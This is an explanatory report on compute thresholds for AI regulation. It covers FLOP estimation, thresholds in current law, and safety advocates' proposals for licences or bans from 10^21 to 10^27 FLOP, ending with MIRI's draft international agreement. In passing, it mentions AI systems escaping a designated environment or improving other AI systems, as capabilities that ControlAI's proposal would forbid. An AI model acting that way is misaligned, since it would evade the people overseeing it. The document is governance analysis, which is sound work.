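# The case for AI training-compute thresholds far below 10^25 FLOP

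## Training compute and the thresholds now in law

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a legal duty, a licence requirement or a ban applies to the model. Governments began to set such thresholds in 2023, mostly at 10^25 or 10^26 operations, levels that only very large training runs reach. Some safety advocates and treaty drafters, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research nonprofit, want governments to license, monitor or ban training at much lower levels, starting between 10^21 and 10^24. They argue that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and that better methods keep lowering the amount.

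Regulators use training compute because more of it generally yields a more capable model, and because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, adds that outsiders can check the figure afterwards, and that the price of compute keeps small companies and academic researchers below the threshold. This last advantage depends on how high the threshold is set.

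### FLOP and the logarithmic scale

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places. FLOP here means the total number of operations, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The law-journal article likens the total to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would then be the car's speed. Writers on policy sometimes confuse the two. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI laws up to June 2026, spells out FLOPs as operations per second, although the laws it describes count total operations. The same mistake in a statute would make the threshold measure speed instead of total compute.

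Each step in the exponent multiplies the amount of compute by ten, so 10^24 FLOP is one hundredth of 10^26 and 10^21 is one hundred-thousandth. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, equates 10^27 FLOP with 30 million years of work by a standard laptop. At that rate, 10^24 FLOP would take the laptop 30,000 years and 10^21 would take it 30 years.

A logarithmic scale suits training compute because developers have increased it exponentially. According to *Trends in AI* (updated 5 November 2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about ten-thousandfold in total. At that rate, frontier training compute rises from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP in a little under three years.

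### Estimating the compute of a training run

For most language models a short formula gives the total. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets, and a token is a small piece of text, often part of a word. In training, the model first makes a forward pass over each token, in which it produces a prediction. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. A backward pass then works out how to adjust the parameters, and it costs about twice as much, or 4 FLOP per parameter. The sum is 6 FLOP for every parameter and every token:

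C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If the developer trains on the same data several times, each pass adds to D.

DeepSeek-V3, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, makes a good worked case because it needs one correction. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. The idle parameters do no arithmetic, so N includes only the active ones, of which DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

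6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, about a thirtieth of the American threshold of 10^26, and more than three times a threshold of 10^24.

The formula leaves out some computation, mainly the part that grows with the length of the texts, but this seems to matter little in practice. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, compared the formula with a detailed count for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the detailed count gave 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

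One can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the length of the run, and the share of peak speed they achieved. That share is usually between 20% and 60%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for AI training, peaks near 10^15 FLOP/s in the usual number format. At 40% of peak, one H100 takes about 29 days to perform 10^21 FLOP. In the same time, a thousand H100s perform 10^24 FLOP and a hundred thousand perform 10^26.

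Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method to regulators because it works for any training technique and does not require a company to reveal its model's design. Epoch AI, which has to make its estimates from outside the companies, prefers to count operations where it can, because the hardware method would often require it to guess the utilisation. When the necessary details are public, the two methods mostly agree to within a factor of two.

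Estimates of training compute are less accurate when the details of a run are not public. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its methods, gives each figure a 90% confidence range, which is a factor of 3 either way for the best-documented models, 10 for the next group and 31 for the most speculative. These ranges can include values on both sides of a legal threshold. CSIS counts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 among three models above 10^26 FLOP and cites Epoch AI for it, while Epoch AI's own list of large models puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25. This is mainly a problem for outsiders, because a developer spending tens of millions of dollars on a run keeps close track of its chip-hours.

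Neither method settles which operations should count, so that choice is left to the drafter. Most published estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from broad data. The EU's law counts compute cumulatively, and its recitals (the explanatory preamble) also include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training text written by other models). Erben and colleagues would count all computation that directly changes the finished model's parameters. They would exclude abandoned experiments and the generation of synthetic data that a developer could reuse elsewhere, though they acknowledge that the recital suggests counting synthetic data.

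### What each level buys

The table lists one well-known model at each power of ten. The models come from Epoch AI's series on training costs, whose newest entry dates from July 2025.

| Level (FLOP) | Model | Estimated training compute | Rough cost (2023 US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | 1.9 × 10^21 | $4,000 |
| 10^22 | Megatron-BERT (Nvidia, 2019) | 2.2 × 10^22 | $200,000 |
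| 10^23 | GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 3.1 × 10^23 | $2 million |
| 10^24 | PaLM (Google, 2022) | 2.5 × 10^24 | $3 million |
| 10^25 | GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | $40 million |
| 10^26 | Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | 5.0 × 10^26 | $500 million |

The cost estimates are less reliable than the compute estimates. Epoch AI spreads the price of a computing cluster over its working life and charges each run for the time it used, so its figures differ from what a customer would pay to rent the same chips. The estimates also vary widely relative to compute. AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 game-playing system, used about a third of GPT-3's compute, but its estimated cost is a twentieth of GPT-3's. The estimates exclude salaries and failed experiments. They also reflect chip prices at the time of each run. AI chips have delivered about 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023, so the chips for a given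 run cost roughly a third of what they did three years ago.

Grok 4, in the bottom row, probably no longer represents the frontier. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* describes a database of more than 3,700 models, last updated on 24 November 2026. Epoch AI still names Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but developers seldom publish their training compute. If the fivefold annual growth has continued, the largest runs of 2026 are well above 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

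### Reports, licences and bans

The effect of a compute threshold depends on what the law requires of developers who cross it. The mildest requirement is to report the model to an authority or the public, perhaps with test results and a safety plan, while training goes ahead. Under a licence requirement, the developer must wait for an authority's approval before training or releasing the model, and the authority may refuse. Under a ban, nobody may train a model above the threshold, whatever precautions they offer.

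The same threshold can therefore be lenient or severe, depending on what it triggers. At 10^23 FLOP, a reporting duty would mean some paperwork for a company, while a ban would have stopped GPT-3. Setting the threshold in the wrong place does much more harm if it triggers a ban. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends a lenient approach that uses compute to select models for closer scrutiny and includes a mechanism for updating the threshold.

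### The lines in force and pending

The 10^26 FLOP threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* calls it the first living example of a compute threshold. The order required developers to report models trained with more compute than this. The threshold was almost five times the training compute of GPT-4, the largest model in Epoch AI's cost series at the time. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025, a month before the release of Grok-3, the first model above 10^26 in Epoch AI's data, so by public estimates no model crossed the threshold while the order was in force. CSIS finds that most state bills on frontier AI still use 10^26 as their reference point, and that negotiators of the EU's law used it as a benchmark.

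The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and so may pose systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Commission's AI Office can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the same duties then apply.

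The EU already has a lower threshold too, though it carries light duties. The European Commission set it in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the Act. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training exceeded 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission associates that amount of compute with a one-billion-parameter model trained on a large dataset, which would be about 17 trillion tokens by the formula above. Providers of these models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content.

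The lower figure is only indicative. The law firm Freshfields notes that a model above it is not covered if it performs a narrow task such as transcribing speech, and that a model below it can still be covered if it is general enough. The Commission's draft had proposed 10^22. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original.

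These European duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, as Xinhua reported in *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Amendments to the Act in 2026 postponed the rules for certain high-risk AI systems but did not delay enforcement against providers of general-purpose models. The Commission may now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

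It is less certain that the 10^25 threshold will last. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were about to pass it, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. Most of the pressure appears to be to raise it. Erben and colleagues suggest using the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which would mean raising it regularly as training runs grow. Supporters of a low threshold want it lowered instead.

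In the United States, California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and pairs it with a revenue test of $500 million a year. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, ended up with the same combination. Both laws require developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents to the authorities, but neither requires them to get permission to train a model.

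A pending federal bill, S.2938, would go further at the same threshold. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to require the Secretary of Energy*, developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights (the learned parameters). Nobody could deploy such a system commercially without complying, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. This is close to requiring a licence for release, although the summary describes no approval that the department could withhold. The bill would not restrict training itself.

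## Choosing what happens at the line: the proposals from 2023 to 2026

The laws now in force mostly require developers to provide reports and safety plans, and leave them free to train. Proposals to license or forbid training have come largely from nonprofits and campaigners, and a few people wrote many of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI and wrote a book in 2025 with its president, Nate Soares. Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI, a British campaign group, and later wrote a plan with Tolga Bilge, who also has a draft treaty of his own. PauseAI is an activist network that wants a worldwide halt to training the most powerful models. The Center for AI Policy, based in Washington, lobbied Congress. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. The Existential Risk Observatory, from the Netherlands, drafted the Conditional AI Safety Treaty.

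The table lists their main proposals. Its last column applies each one to DeepSeek-V3, which used 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Proposal | Date | Approval or regulation from | Ban from | Effect on DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* | March 2023 | None | "Large" runs; no number | Probably banned |
| AI treaty open letter | 2023 | No number | No number | Unclear |
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | November 2023 | 10^21 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
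| Bilge's treaty | Undated | 10^23 FLOP (joint laboratory only) | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Joint laboratory only |
| Center for AI Policy, first act | March 2024 | 10^24 FLOP | None | Regulated |
| ControlAI, *A Narrow Path* | 2024 | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | 10^27 FLOP | No training licence needed |
| PauseAI | October 2024, revised since | 1 billion parameters | 10^25 FLOP, 10^12 parameters or a capability test | Banned by the capability test |
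| Aguirre, *Keep the Future Human* | 2025 | 10^25 FLOP (report) | 10^27 FLOP | None |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | 2024, in full 2025 | Safety institutes decide | After a failed audit | Depends on the institutes |
| Center for AI Policy, second act | April 2025 | $1 billion spent on training | None | Exempt |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's book | 2025 | More than eight top chips | None by FLOP | Monitored chips only |
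| MIRI's draft agreement | 2025, published 2026 | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | Banned |

### A ceiling that moves down

In March 2023, Yudkowsky responded in *TIME* to an open letter that asked AI laboratories for a six-month pause. He thought six months was far too short. He argued that the field had taken more than sixty years to reach the AI of 2023, and that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long, with no chance to learn from a failed first attempt. He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs. States would shut down the large chip clusters, track every AI chip sold and cap the compute that anyone may use in training. They would lower the cap over the years as training algorithms improved.

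Yudkowsky would give governments and armies no exemption. He did consider one for AI trained only on biology and not on text from the internet, but he would have dropped it at the first sign that it complicated the agreement. He gave no number for what counts as large, so a drafter would have to choose one. The most disputed part was the enforcement, because Yudkowsky wanted states to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even in a country that had never joined the agreement. This follows from how likely he thinks extinction is. Someone who puts the chance at 10% could accept the falling ceiling and still think the airstrikes more dangerous than the data centre.

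The AI treaty open letter asked governments for something similar in milder terms. It proposed international compute thresholds with a procedure for lowering them, a joint safety laboratory modeled on CERN, and a commission to monitor compliance. It didn't specify a number or the legal effect of crossing a threshold. The signatories probably meant a cap, since their stated aim was to stop AI capabilities from escalating unchecked, but a reporting duty would also fit the wording.

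Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed two thresholds in a draft treaty of November 2023. Developers of models trained with at least 10^21 FLOP, the Danger Threshold, would have to show that they follow safeguards such as information security, outside audits and estimates of the probability of an accident. States would have to prohibit models trained with 10^24 FLOP or more, the Moratorium Threshold. They would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds. An international agency could lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely.

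This prohibition is much broader than a ban on training, because it also covers deployment, possession and use. GPT-4 and PaLM had both been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP when Miotti and Wasil wrote, so OpenAI and Google would have had to withdraw them. Today the rule would also apply to private individuals, because anyone can download DeepSeek-V3, and keeping a copy would be unlawful in every state that joined.

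A legislator would also need to close some gaps in the draft. It requires states to report "large concentrations" of advanced hardware without defining them. It takes effect after only two ratifications, and any state can leave on six months' notice. Its definition of a FLOP covers only 32-bit operations, but developers now do most of their training in 16-bit or smaller number formats. Read literally, the thresholds would miss most of the arithmetic in a modern training run. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, Aguirre (2023) counts in 16-bit operations instead and asks for conversion factors for the other formats.

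The proposals also disagree about who may cross the line. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals by Scholefield, Martin and Barten, reports that Miotti and Wasil elsewhere reserve models above 10^24 FLOP for a single international body, the Multinational AGI Consortium. Bilge would reserve everything above 10^23 for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory, which would itself be capped at 2.5 × 10^25, slightly more than GPT-4's estimated compute. Such a laboratory could study how to make advanced AI safe, and its work might attract the technical experts that a treaty body needs. But the exemption is hard to reconcile with the reason for the cap, because a system that nobody knows how to build safely is dangerous whoever builds it. States would also be less willing to accept a limit that somebody else may exceed. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose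 has no exemption for an international institute.

### PauseAI's billion parameters, converted into FLOP

PauseAI (2024) also proposes two tiers, but it measures the lower one in parameters. An international agency would have to approve new training runs for models above a certain size, and PauseAI suggests one billion parameters. Developers would have to guarantee safety before training any general model more powerful than GPT-4. PauseAI counts a model as more powerful than GPT-4 if it has more than 10^12 parameters, if its training uses more than 10^25 FLOP, or if its developers expect its capabilities to exceed GPT-4's. Nobody can give such a guarantee at present, so the upper tier is a ban in practice. PauseAI accepts that the ban could be permanent, because aligning AI with human intentions may be impossible.

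How low the billion-parameter line is depends on how much data the developer uses. A much-cited DeepMind estimate from 2022 puts the most efficient use of training compute at about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with one billion parameters would then train on 20 billion tokens, and the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D gives:

6 × 10^9 × (20 × 10^9) = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP

This is the lowest threshold in the table. A single H100 could reach it in three and a half days. Under it, GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, would have needed an international agency's approval in 2019.

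Developers now train small models on far more data than this, because a small model is cheaper to run once they have finished it. With the 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for V3, the same one-billion-parameter model needs about 740 times as much compute:

6 × 10^9 × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 8.9 × 10^22 FLOP

This is close to the 10^23 FLOP at which the European Commission begins to treat a model as general-purpose. PauseAI's lower line can therefore fall almost anywhere between 10^20 and 10^23 FLOP, depending on a choice the developer makes. A company could also stay under the line by training a model with 900 million parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which would use 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP without needing approval. A line set in FLOP would prevent this, which is presumably one reason most other drafters use FLOP.

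The trillion-parameter limit in the upper tier adds little for ordinary models, because a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter reaches 10^25 FLOP at about 290 billion parameters. The limit matters for mixture-of-experts models, most of whose parameters are idle at any moment. A model with just over a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, would use only about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens, but PauseAI's rule would still forbid it.

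PauseAI has changed the proposal at least twice since. PauseAI (2025) kept the figures for parameters and FLOP but, instead of comparing models with GPT-4, set a limit of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects. GPT-4 had scored about 86%. DeepSeek reported 88.5% for V3, so this limit would have banned a model trained with a third of the permitted compute. As methods improve, smaller and smaller models will reach 86%, and the ban will cover them without anyone voting to extend it.

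By April 2026, PauseAI (2026) had named the proposed agency the AI Safety Agency and added a role for countries in deciding what happens after a pause. A large enough coalition would be able to veto the deployment of a superhuman system, even a safe one, and to object to the values its developers had given it.

Joep Meindertsma of PauseAI also co-wrote a more technical plan, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). It describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would use chip tracking, export controls and limits built into hardware to stop training above a threshold. Its example of an initial ceiling is 10^25 FLOP, and crossing that ceiling would trigger higher scrutiny. In *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a comparison of eight enforcement proposals, the same figure appears as a strict limit above which training is forbidden.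 A legislator who borrowed the figure would still have to choose whether crossing it leads to more scrutiny or is banned outright.

### Licences, and a retreat from 10^24

A threshold that triggers a licence requirement can be set lower than one that triggers a ban. Robert Trager and colleagues suggested a licensing threshold of 10^24 FLOP in 2023, according to Scholefield and colleagues. Firms would need a licence to train above it, and cloud providers could refuse to serve firms without one. An international organisation would certify that each state enforced the rules. Certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states, which would give the uncertified states a reason to join.

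The Center for AI Policy in Washington also proposed a threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Its *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), model legislation for members of Congress to adapt, sorted AI systems by how much concern they raised and began the "medium-concern" class at that threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considered the figure too low. The act also included permits, hardware monitoring, new rules on civil liability, a dedicated government office and emergency powers. The Center presented it as the counterpart of one part of the 284-page action plan that Gladstone AI, an American company, wrote for the State Department in 2024, but said it did not agree with everything in the plan.

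Thirteen months later the Center for AI Policy (2025) published a second, much narrower proposal, the Responsible AI Act of 2025. It exempts developers that spend less than $1 billion on training, as well as narrow AI of limited application. Developers above that level would need a permit to deploy a model. To get one, they would have to convince independent auditors that their safeguards could prevent a catastrophe. A new Frontier AI Administration would review the audits and could demand more.

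A $1 billion threshold is very high. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP and cost about $500 million, so at the same price $1 billion would buy 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the figure in the first act. Grok 4 itself might have been exempt, depending on which costs the law counts. A dollar threshold also allows developers to use more compute without a permit each year, as chips deliver more for the money, whereas Yudkowsky's ceiling falls over time.

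The Center for AI Policy presented the second act as a balanced framework that would let innovation flourish. Its *Model Legislation* (2025) calls the act relatively ambitious by the standards of Congress in mid-2025, but also something like the minimum needed to give humanity "a reasonable shot at survival", and offers help with compromise bills. It is hard to see how that minimum could exempt a $900 million training run if 10^24 FLOP had been a cause for concern a year earlier. The political mood in Washington probably explains more of the change than any new estimate of the danger.

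The second act also lets a company finish a dangerous model before anyone can refuse permission. Aguirre objects to this order in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He argues that once a company has paid for a powerful model, it will be under enormous pressure to use it, and others will be tempted to leak or steal it.

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for national governments, would require developers to get a licence before training a model, but only if training uses 10^25 FLOP or more. These developers would also have to submit plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting a system down. Anyone who builds applications on a licensed model would need a separate licence, which the regulator would grant automatically unless the application makes the model significantly more capable.

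Under ControlAI's proposal, data centres and cloud companies would need a third licence if they operate more than 10^17 FLOP/s, the peak speed of about a hundred H100s. At 40% of that speed, a hundred H100s would take about eight years to reach 10^25 FLOP, so the proposal would regulate chips at a far smaller scale than models. It would also forbid certain capabilities, such as improving other AI systems or escaping from a designated environment, however much compute a model used. These rules make the high training threshold less lenient than it looks, provided the regulator can detect a forbidden capability in a model that never needed a licence.

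*A Narrow Path*, the longer plan that Miotti and Bilge wrote with Dave Kasten and James Newport in 2024, uses the same figures for licences. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it also sets an absolute cap of 10^27 FLOP. The plan's first phase is meant to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for twenty years.

### A limit on chips

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the question in 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that governments should set the limit low because nobody knows where the danger begins. They suggest that nobody be allowed to own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

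Eight H100s running at 40% of their peak speed perform about 10^23 FLOP in a year. Their owner could perform a third of GPT-3's training computation each year without oversight, but would need about 33 years to repeat DeepSeek-V3's. Inspectors can count chips more easily than past operations, but a limit on chips does not stop a patient owner from accumulating FLOP, and several owners could each keep eight chips and combine them over the internet.

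The draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It* website does set its thresholds in FLOP. Under Article IV, anyone may conduct a training run of less than 10^22 FLOP without asking the treaty's agency. Eight H100s would reach that figure in 36 days. A state that discovers a training run above the permitted thresholds must report and halt it, and the run may resume only with the agency's approval. The agency's executive council can also allow specific exceptions by a two-thirds majority. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026), uses the same lower figure and would monitor training from 10^22 FLOP and ban it from 10^24.

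### Why safety advocates disagree about the number

The proposed bans begin at thresholds from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold range, even though the people proposing them all fear that AI could kill everyone. Nearly all the lower thresholds, down to PauseAI's 10^20, are for approval or monitoring. Individual authors have also changed their thresholds. Miotti raised his threshold for a ban from 10^24 in 2023 to 10^27 in 2024, and his threshold for regulation from 10^21 to 10^25.

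Aguirre proposes a hard limit of 10^27 FLOP as a backstop against runaway superintelligence, along with a limit on computing speed and a duty to report from 10^25 FLOP. He concedes that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent human-level AI capable of serious harm "unless it is quite low". To address that danger, he relies on liability and on licensing rules that get stricter as systems become more capable. The developer of a system that combined high autonomy, generality and intelligence would be liable for any harm it caused, even if the developer was not at fault, and executives would sometimes be criminally liable. Aguirre expects most companies to avoid such systems if they have to bear the risk themselves.

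A supporter of a low line can agree with all of this about compute and still distrust liability. Damages deter a company only if the company and the courts both survive the harm. Aguirre wants personal liability because he expects lawsuits to take years and end in fines too small to matter to the largest companies. He also calls liability the wrong mechanism for preventing large-scale risks in the long run. Liability's advantage is that legislators could enact it faster than a full system of regulation. His cap would place requirements on only a few large companies, though he still expects objections over privacy and surveillance. He also endorses *A Narrow Path*, but thinks it would take even more political will than his own plan.

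In 2025, Aguirre chose a cap of 10^27 FLOP because it was above any system that existed at the time, rather than deriving it from an estimate of where superintelligence begins. He added that a larger or smaller number might prove justified. In 2023 he had suggested that the boundary between human-competitive and superhuman AI might be a hundred times lower, at 10^25 FLOP, which is roughly the compute used to train GPT-4. He noted that a brain performing 10^16 operations a second would perform about the same number in thirty years.

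That margin has probably disappeared. Grok 4 had already reached half the cap in July 2025, and if the compute used in the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, it would have passed 10^27 FLOP about five months later. A government that adopted Aguirre's cap today might therefore ban training runs as large as the current largest ones, which would be much more severe than what he proposed.

The totals also cover different things. Keep the Future Human, in the appendix that defines its cap, counts data preparation, training, fine-tuning and the computation a model does when it answers. If another AI model produced some of the training data, the compute used for that model counts too, and so on back to the point where a person significantly changed the material. Published estimates usually leave most of this out, so a model could be well under 10^27 by Epoch AI's estimate and over it by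 Aguirre's. His cap is therefore somewhat lower than it appears beside the others.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* sets no specific compute threshold. It builds on "if-then commitments", which are promises to act if a model shows a specified dangerous capability. Scholefield and colleagues turned the idea into a list of provisions. National AI safety institutes would set and revise a compute threshold, and models above it would undergo audits during development. If the institutes judged a model's risk unacceptable, states would have to pause its development. The threshold's exact level matters less under this system because it only determines which models are audited.

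The drawback is that everything then depends on the audits. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not yet know how to make evaluations valid, reliable and comprehensive, and they cite the UK's own institute, which says its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Al Ramiah and colleagues see these limits as a reason to make compute the primary trigger, since tests for known dangers can miss unknown ones.

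Drafters also have to decide who bears the burden of proof. Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence that a model is safe. Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, assumes that policymakers will need convincing evidence of danger before they halt anything, and recommends designing tests that could supply it. If the rule requires evidence of safety, developers would have to show it early under a low line, while models are still weak. If halting a model requires evidence of danger, most models just above a low line would pass easily, and the authority would have spent much of its effort on them.

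## How a ban with a monitored band would work: MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft agreement puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to train a large model. The institute's Technical Governance Team published it in November 2025, and Scher and colleagues left the thresholds unchanged when they presented it at a conference in 2026. It has fifteen articles, nearly all with commentary, and is probably the most detailed text available to anyone drafting a low threshold. The team calls the numbers best guesses and expects negotiators to revise them.

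The United States and China would lead a coalition of states. At first, the two countries would be the only members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body, headed by a Director-General, would examine training runs and update the technical rules.

Article IV sets limits on training that depend on the size of the run and whether the model predates the agreement.

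| Compute used in the run | New model | Model older than the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Free | Free |
| 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Banned |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | Banned |

### What counts as a training run

Article II defines a training run as any computation that adjusts a model's parameters through learning or search. This includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and large searches for the best training settings. Scholefield and colleagues note disagreement about which operations to count. MIRI's draft counts post-training but not the computation a finished model does when people use it. It apparently also leaves out synthetic data generation, which the EU's recitals include.

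Developers would count the operations they perform or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so switching to 8-bit arithmetic would not lower their total. This also avoids the gap in Miotti and Wasil's 32-bit definition.

Article II presumes that the purpose of any unauthorised run that breaks these limits is to create superintelligence. Article XII lets states respond to such attempts with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyber operations or military strikes on the hardware. The response must be necessary and proportionate, so a run that reached 1.01 × 10^24 FLOP by mistake should not lead to an airstrike. But the presumption has no exception for mistakes, and a careful drafter would probably add one.

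### Getting a run approved

To get approval for a run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer's government must give the Technical Body all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP before the run starts. The Technical Body's staff examine the data under supervision, either at the training facility or through a secure system that logs their access. They can reject the run if they don't get enough access. They also agree in advance on small changes the developer may make during training, and the developer must report each one it makes.

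Inspectors representing the United States and China must then approve the run in writing and be present at the facility. Either country's inspectors can refuse or demand changes. This applies in every member state, so a company in Toronto would need American and Chinese consent to train a model in its own data centre.

Article IV sets no deadline for the inspectors and doesn't limit their grounds for refusing. A government could take a refusal to the Executive Council as a dispute, but the council initially consists of the same two countries and can't act without both of them.

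The inspectors also check that the training code uses only techniques on a whitelist kept by the Technical Body. These include model architectures, optimisers (procedures that adjust the parameters), and methods for selecting or generating data and dividing the work among chips. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, developers could keep using algorithms from before the agreement, while inspectors would flag anything newer as a sign of forbidden research. The whitelist is meant to stop developers from training ever more capable models with the same permitted amount of compute.

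This check would be hard to carry out. Companies keep many of their methods secret, so the Technical Body could not list them all on the first day. A company would have to disclose an unpublished technique to get it onto the list, or stop using it in runs above 10^22 FLOP. Inspectors would also need to recognise unlisted techniques in a large body of code written by people who might have reason to disguise those techniques.

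Once training starts, the Technical Body may monitor the run and request the finished model and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. If it finds "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", it can pause that run or a whole class of runs until it considers them safe. Article IV doesn't define "worrisome". The Technical Body may also test the finished model, partly to check whether the thresholds still make sense.

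Under the draft agreement, it would be harder to pause a training run than to refuse it permission to start. Article III lets each member of the Executive Council veto the Technical Body's decisions, which appear to include pause orders. If so, China could prevent an American run from starting, but the United States could veto an order to pause it once it had started. Inspectors would therefore have to raise their doubts before training, when they know least about the model.

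Developers would also have to trust the American and Chinese governments with their commercial secrets. Inspectors may not remove data or storage devices from the facility, but the Technical Body would share information about declared runs with both governments, and Article X forbids it to withhold anything from them.

### When silence meant consent

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, is an earlier version of the agreement with the same thresholds. It has no whitelist and doesn't require written consent from inspectors. A new International Superintelligence Agency would review the reports and keep them confidential unless it found a violation. If the agency did not respond within 30 days, the developer could go ahead.

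This gave developers limited protection. *If Anyone Builds It* explains that the agency could extend the 30 days as often as it liked by giving notice, and that a government's only remedy for excessive delay was to appeal to the director or the council. Still, a run could go ahead unless the agency acted to stop it, whereas under the November draft a run can't start until inspectors act.

People who fear that one bad run could be fatal have reason to prefer the new default, because an understaffed agency can't approve a dangerous run by failing to respond. But the default also lets either country stall the other's AI industry without giving a reason, and the other would presumably retaliate. If that happened often, the monitored band would become a ban starting at 10^22 FLOP. A drafter could reduce this risk by keeping the requirement for written consent and adding a deadline by which inspectors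 must either approve a run or explain their refusal.

### The separate limit for existing models

A ban on new training above 10^24 FLOP would not affect models that already exist. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that level by mid-2025. Many have open weights, so anyone can download them, and no treaty could recall every copy. MIRI's draft therefore lets people keep using existing models but forbids large modifications by limiting post-training to 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new models.

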